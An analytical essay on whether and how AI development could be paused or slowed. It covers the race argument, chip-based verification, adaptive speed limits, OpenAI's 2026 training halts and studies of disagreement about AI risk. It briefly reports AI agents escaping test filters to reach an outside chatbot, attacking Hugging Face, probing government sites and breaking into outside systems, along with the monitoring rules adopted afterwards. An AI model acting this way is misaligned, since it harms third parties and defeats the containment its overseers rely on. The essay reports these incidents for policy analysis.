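Barnett and colleagues propose a sensible test for the third step of their argument: whether societies have held back a technology that had no good substitute. The near-halt of nuclear power in the United States proves little, because Americans could burn coal and gas instead. They treat human cloning as a real but weak counterexample, because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

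They regard nuclear weapons as the real test, since nothing else is nearly as destructive, and they note that many countries built them anyway. But fewer countries did so than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began programmes and abandoned them, and South Africa dismantled the weapons it had made. Treaties, alliances and American pressure explain much of this restraint. Still, the countries that felt most threatened by a nuclear rival mostly went ahead, as anyone worried about a race would expect.

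Other attempts failed outright. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but the controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

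A finished AI model, like encryption software, is a file that anyone can copy, so no government can recall it once its developer publishes it or a thief steals it. But training the most advanced models takes scarce chips and enormous amounts of electricity, much as making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling who trains such a model than of controlling it after it has spread.

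### The race argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to persuade or force those countries to stop.

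He fears their victory partly because AI could make dictators less dependent on people, who sometimes refuse orders. Armed drones that need no pilots could carry out those orders, and an AI that could read all of a country's communications could pick out dissent before it spread. A small lead might also grow until nobody could catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, though he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, as possible abusers.

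Suppose a careful developer would run a 15% risk of catastrophe by building powerful AI now, and a careless rival would run a 25% risk. If only the careful developer stops, the risk rises to 25%. If both wait two years for better safety methods, it might fall to 10% whoever builds first. Racing is therefore safer than stopping alone, but less safe than stopping together. But each side may think it is the careful one. The argument against stopping alone is also much weaker for someone who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects disaster whoever wins.

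How much one country can slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is. The research group Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months, on average, since 2023. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the United States would still be slightly ahead after a six-month pause but about five months behind after a year-long one. Their progress might slow as they caught up, though, because it is easier to follow others' advances than to make new ones.

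Amodei wants to widen the gap. He says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the democracies should refuse to sell it the chips or the machines for making them. They could then use the extra time to build AI more carefully. He thinks this would gain a few years at most, since China will eventually make its own chips. His position is less absolute than "untenable" suggests, because he believes a modest slowdown is possible if China slows down too. It is also convenient for the head of an American AI company, which could keep building while its Chinese competitors ran short of chips, though that does not make it wrong.

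### Could anyone check an agreement?

Amodei is pessimistic about agreements partly because they lack any means of enforcement. Supporters of an agreement reply that inspectors could track the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that consume as much electricity as a city, and the buildings and their cooling equipment are visible to satellites. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory.

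In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could also store occasional snapshots of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later tell what the chips had been used for. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 1% of them for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the misused chips.

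Sampling cannot detect chips that a country never declared, and smugglers have already moved advanced chips past export controls. Verification would also get harder every year. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now will take about 3,000 in five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary-looking building. Inspections therefore suit a pause of a few years much better than a permanent ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems came within reach, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

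### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Agreements and laws could slow AI development without stopping it completely. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a company that is scaling up a technology nobody fully understands. They distinguish two ways to learn about it. People can learn by doing, which means expanding the technology and seeing what happens, but this may commit them to something dangerous. They can also learn by waiting, which means holding its scale fixed while more becomes known over time, but this postpones any benefits.

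Waiting is valuable because some steps are irreversible. Suppose a technology can't be withdrawn once launched, and is equally likely to bring society a gain of 100 or a loss of 80. Launching it now has an expected value of 10. If people wait a year, they learn which kind it is, but a good technology is then worth only 90. They launch it if it is good and drop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 45. Now suppose they could withdraw a bad technology after a year, at a loss of only 8. Launching at once would then have an expected value of 46, and there would be no reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and in this example it comes entirely from the launch being permanent.

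A company may judge the same case differently. If it gets all of the gain but bears only a tenth of the loss, launching now is worth 46 to the company and waiting is worth 45, so it launches. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model covers any company that gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does.

Their remedy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology, and raises it as the evidence allows. The company may do as it likes below the maximum, with no tax or penalty. The regulator chooses the maximum by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, given only what it knows now.

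Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that the rule gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, even though the regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot improve on the path it would have chosen itself. If the company knows more and decides to go slower than the limit, society gains, because the company bears so little of the harm that any risk it worries about should worry everyone else more.

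A regulator may announce a policy and later prefer another, and a company that foresees this will plan for the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem shows that, among all the rules with the same guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to change course, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters for AI because a government under pressure could easily abandon a pause it had promised.

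The theorems assume that the regulator knows how much society would gain or lose in each case and how likely each case is, can measure the technology's scale, and can enforce an absolute limit. The model also has only one company, with no rival at home or abroad, so it does not address the race argument. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would monitor it. They show that their results still hold when waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

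They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models was premature, because continued scaling taught people a great deal and did no significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Bans, short pauses and conditions

The main proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long:

| Design | What it stops | When it ends | What it depends on |
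|---|---|---|---|
| Global ban (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Advanced AI, large collections of chips and research on better algorithms | No fixed date | Enforcement in every country |
| Short pause (Bostrom) | Full deployment, once human-level AI exists | After some months or a few years | A developer with a lead, or a few that agree |
| Conditional limits (Amodei) | The release of models that fail safety tests | When the model passes | Tests that detect the danger |
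| Adaptive speed limit (Koh and Sanguanmoo) | Growth beyond a changing maximum | As reassuring evidence arrives | A regulator that can measure and enforce |

Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to be strict because they think a single violation could kill everyone. They suggest nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Training needs fewer chips each year as algorithms improve. Banning research on algorithms would address this, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since researchers can do a lot of the work on a whiteboard.

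Bostrom's short pause requires less of governments. In the version he finds most attractive, the leading developer uses its lead time to take extra precautions. This requires no new agency, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he admits that any lead is currently only a few months, while in his own models the best pause is often longer than a year. For a pause that long, the leader would need its competitors to stop too, and he thinks a clear enough danger might persuade them.

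Later in 2026, Amodei proposed conditional limits in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with aviation as his example. An approved outside body would test the most powerful models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly. He would consider stricter measures if AI came to look more like nuclear material than aircraft.

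Blocking the release of models that fail safety tests has the advantage of stopping only what looks dangerous. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security exercises. A rule about release would not have prevented either incident, so a government that wanted to prevent them would also have to regulate what companies do with AI internally. Choosing the tests is also difficult. Amodei says of Anthropic's own safety policy that when there is a fixed list of requirements, nearly all the effort tends to go to items that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks are not on the list.

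### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom gives more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several are about timing. If governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it matters. If campaigners fail to get a pause and the catastrophe they predicted doesn't happen, people may not believe the next warning.

In other cases a pause moves the danger elsewhere. Developers may go underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would shift work from civilian laboratories to military ones, with more emphasis on weapons and less outside scrutiny. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this, but countries might cheat or come into conflict over accusations of cheating, and the enforcement system needed to catch them could be used for tyranny.

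A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs once it ended. Suppose governments halt large training runs for four years, but the computing power available for AI keeps doubling every year. The first run after the pause could then be 16 times as large as the last one before it, and people would have had no chance to get used to models of intermediate size. A ban that also covered chips would prevent this jump, which is one point in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares's stricter design.

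Bostrom's remaining worry is that a pause might never end. On launch day, people may say "not today" and keep saying it, especially if the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait. The opposite fear is that a pause will collapse. A rule that ties the end of a pause to evidence addresses both fears better than a fixed date does. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his list, so it is most useful as a set of design faults to avoid. He also allows that a failed campaign could do some good, such as attracting money to safety research.

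### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted afterwards. Automatic monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Some work stayed suspended for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many workloads would not restart until the company had moved them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

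The second halt came in September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filters around its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human team received it three minutes later. OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its latest models, abandoned the run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT kept running throughout. OpenAI later said the halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

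So a company can stop, even in fierce competition, and OpenAI expects to do it again. But the pauses were small. Each general halt lasted about two weeks, short enough for a company with a lead of a few months to stay well ahead, and neither interrupted the products that customers pay for. OpenAI stopped to repair its defences, not to wait for a better understanding of alignment. It also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company that bears only part of the harm tends to resume too soon.

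OpenAI's competitors did not pause with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic later suspended training that it considered inessential and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. All the leading companies signed a letter about "pacing" (a word Axios considered rather bland) the most advanced AI.

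Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that by late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Anthropic's Amodei had asked for a moderate one, so his position had changed less since his January essay than it might seem. Still, the two men best placed to argue that competition makes a slowdown impossible were now asking for one. Neither could achieve it without the other companies, and probably not without governments.

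Governments have done little so far to limit the pace of AI development. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These laws give regulators information but don't restrict development. Amodei also supports two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. The bills would slow China without limiting how fast American companies develop AI.

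President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". But a country can slow down most safely when it has a large lead. The agreement is modest, but arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began modestly, with an emergency hotline in 1963. Their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles followed in 1972, and the same nine-year gap would put a first limit on AI in 2035.

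## Where optimists and safety advocates disagree

Any limit on AI, in 2035 or sooner, would need the support of people who now think such a limit is unnecessary or wrong. The chance of persuading them depends on why the two sides disagree. People can settle a dispute about present facts by collecting data, and can partly settle one about forecasts by waiting. If they use a word differently, they only need to explain what they mean by it. But if they want different things, better evidence may not change anyone's mind, and they will have to bargain.

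Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which kind of dispute this is. They analysed nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to summarise what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then to break the summaries down into conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

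### Five kinds of premise

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. The examples below paraphrase points from LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. The percentages are for the whole debate on existential risk.

| Type | What it asserts | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Something is or was so | No complex program has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
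| Forecast | Something will be so | People's AI assistants will be as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause | One thing leads to another | Breakthroughs spread quickly, which stops anyone from keeping a decisive lead | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definition | What a term covers | Controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.1% |
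| Value | Something is good or bad | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy contradict each other on seven points, but only three are root disagreements, meaning that they don't depend on any other. The first is a forecast about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether a large number of well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. People have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and the third disagreement, which the models classed as factual, is whether that pattern applies to dangers that allow no recovery. The other four disagreements all follow from the forecast, so if the two men agreed about the pace of development, five of the seven would disappear.

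Calling this disagreement "factual" is questionable because both men could accept the same history of countermeasures and still disagree about its relevance to AI, much as people who accept Pinker's figures disagree about what they imply for the future.

The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, compared with less than two fifths of the premises. Disagreements about present facts were half as common as the number of factual premises would suggest, and disagreements about values were also rarer than expected.

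Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which was the most common pessimistic argument. Ten speakers made the most common optimistic argument, that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near future. Other optimists argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow it rather than design it.

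An optimist in this study is someone who is unworried about extinction, perhaps because she expects little from the technology. Anyone who wants superintelligence soon because present medicine is too primitive cannot use that argument, which is the most common one among optimists. She has to agree with the pessimists that superintelligence is possible soon and disagree with them about what it would do.

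### How far to trust the podcast study

The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of opinion, and the host's questions influence what they talk about. Each conclusion also appears in dozens of pairs, so the 9,182 comparisons contain much less information than 9,182 independent ones would. Koçak and colleagues account for this repetition in their margins of error, but causes and forecasts still stand out clearly.

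The treatment of unstated premises is a bigger worry. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left out at least one step, and the models filled it in by assuming that the argument was meant to make sense. Speakers left out values most often, in 42.5% of cases. The finding that values cause little disagreement therefore depends partly on how accurately the models inferred what the speakers cared about.

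The models seem to have extracted the arguments well. Two doctoral students studied 30 of the summaries and drew out the arguments themselves before seeing the models' versions. Both accepted 196 of the models' 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything invented. But the models had also written the summaries, so the students could not notice arguments that the summaries had left out. Koçak and colleagues also study only what people say in public, which may differ from their private reasons, such as a company director's fear of losing to a rival.

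### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about existential risk from AI had to answer their opponents. Eleven were sceptical about the risk, and nine of these were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about it. The two groups read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

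Over the course of the study, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Debate accounted for little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the remaining disagreement did not come from misunderstanding.

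The participants also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from about 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. By this estimate, most of the gap would remain in 2030, though Koçak and colleagues hope that disagreements about forecasts will shrink as evidence accumulates.

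The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed the world would change slowly, as it usually does, while the concerned group started from the example of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, like the one that leads Yudkowsky and Soares to expect extinction.

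That last difference does not fit easily into any of the five types of premise. It concerns how much weight to give theory versus precedent. Two people can agree on every premise in an argument and still disagree about whether to believe its conclusion.

The wording of the question mattered too. The Institute counted only extinction or an almost total and permanent collapse as existential, so a world where AI ruled over billions of powerless people would not have qualified. When it asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a steep fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the original disagreement was about how quickly and how completely things might go wrong.

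### What insiders and the public expect

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for its future. About 91% of the staff and 39% of the public thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff and 5% of American workers expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then.

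The two groups nevertheless reasoned about unemployment in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the correlation was similarly strong. The researchers suspect that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their views of how the economy works. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task by at least three quarters.

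The comparison has some weaknesses. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, and between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", depending on the question, an option the employees did not have. Opinion can also move quickly. When pollsters repeated the survey in September, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

People who believe in AI's power are not necessarily optimistic about it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the majority, who find AI modestly useful, with the many people building it who worry that it could destroy humanity. However, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that Pew's surveys found the public increasingly apprehensive and AI experts very optimistic. The two accounts are a year apart and may describe different people, since few AI experts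 work on the most advanced models.

Among economists, the disagreement is mostly about what effects a capable AI would have. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey in which the average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, with AI doing by itself tasks that take skilled people days. Yet the median forecast for economic growth was only 2.5% a year. Sacher and colleagues fed their respondents' answers into Anthropic's economic model, which produced median growth figures for 2030 of 5.4% from the public's answers and 17.1% from employees' answers. The public had modest expectations about AI, but the model turned them into growth of more than twice the economists' figure, so much of that difference comes from assumptions about how AI affects the economy.

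### Why values still matter

Values cause little disagreement on the podcast because the guests mostly argue about how dangerous AI is, which no one can settle by choosing a moral view. In models of the best launch date for superintelligence, the choice between moral views can change the date by decades. These models take the danger as given and are used to calculate how much of it people should accept in return for earlier cures.

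Suppose, as a simplification, that the forecasters' figures were the risks of launching superintelligence today, 0.12% according to the sceptics and 20% according to the concerned group, and that safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year. Under the simple rule for when to launch, someone concerned with her own survival would then accept a risk of up to 20%, and someone who cares only about the species would accept about 1%. The sceptics' figure is below both limits, so they would launch now whichever of these views they held. If the risk were 20%, the person concerned with her own survival would still launch now, but the person who cares only about the species would wait 30 years.

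Moral views therefore matter most to people who already think the danger is serious. An optimist who expects no catastrophe does not have to decide how much risk she would accept to cure her mother. Bostrom is unusual because he grants that the risk is high and still considers a launch, so his critics argue with him about consent and future generations. If events convinced more optimists that the risk was high, their dispute with safety advocates might also shift to these moral questions and become harder to settle.

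People can also disagree about the odds and still want similar policies. Several of the sceptical forecasters found their own estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance.

### People on neither side

Some of the best-known critics of the AI industry reject a debate with only these two sides. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people who feared far-off catastrophes, people alarmed by what chatbots and fake videos were doing at the time, and people who cared most about profit and national security. Alliances can also cross political lines. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen points out that the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

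The computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Oldenburg and Papyshev compare its research philosophy with Andreessen's manifesto and with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning of extinction. DAIR wants communities harmed by technology to help decide what people build, and it considers it legitimate to refuse a harmful system even if the system would work. It objects to surveillance, biased software and low pay for workers, all of which exist now. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that this school of thought has influenced the European Union's AI Act, but that some of its adherents consider the harms so deeply rooted that regulation seems futile.

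Present harms and future dangers sometimes overlap. The attack on Hugging Face had a real victim, and it happened because a developer lost control of its agents. A rule that made developers pay for such damage could please both Gebru's allies and people who fear extinction. They would disagree more about where to spend money, since research on superintelligence doesn't help someone who was denied a loan because of faulty software.

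The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru, is more hostile. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that AI safety, as its founders conceived it, has the same goal as the race to build superintelligence: a future in which "posthumans" spread through space. In Torres's view, the two camps disagree only about how to survive the transition, and an "aligned" AI is one that delivers this utopia. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he included anything that would permanently prevent such a future, so never developing the technology would also count as a catastrophe.

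Torres is right that the two camps share a history, and that Yudkowsky and Bostrom hope for a transhumanist future. Torres disagrees with both camps about values and definitions, and the podcast study could easily miss this, because someone who rejects both sides' idea of a good future may never argue about the odds of reaching it. But the criticism applies to only some of the people who now worry about AI. A parent can fear that AI will kill her children without having an opinion about posthumans, and most current alignment research is meant to stop models from lying or breaking into computers. The founders' motives also have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

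Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, doubts both the optimists' forecast and their priorities. In *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, published by Project Syndicate, he warned that the industry's present course could bring lost jobs, misinformation and manipulation without any of the transformative benefits, though he thought it was not too late to change course. His worry applies even if AI is neither very dangerous nor very clever, because a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker can still replace her while adding little to the world's wealth.

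The opposing camps are harder to identify on jobs and human relationships. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on each subject and found that only 37% of the pairs about jobs and 26% of those about relationships contradicted each other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that AI would eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread without government help and about what society owes people who lose from a change that benefits most others. Differences in values caused about a third of the disagreement about companionship. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that chatbots can reduce loneliness, but he thought human company was better in itself.

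Ordinary people also combine views from both camps. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. The most common fear, at 64%, was losing jobs to it. The public's greatest hope therefore matches the optimists' main promise, though its greatest fear is closer to Acemoglu's than to Yudkowsky's. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person. One lawyer in Israel used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read them without it. The interviewees were all Claude users who had agreed to talk to an AI, so the study left out people who refuse to use the technology.
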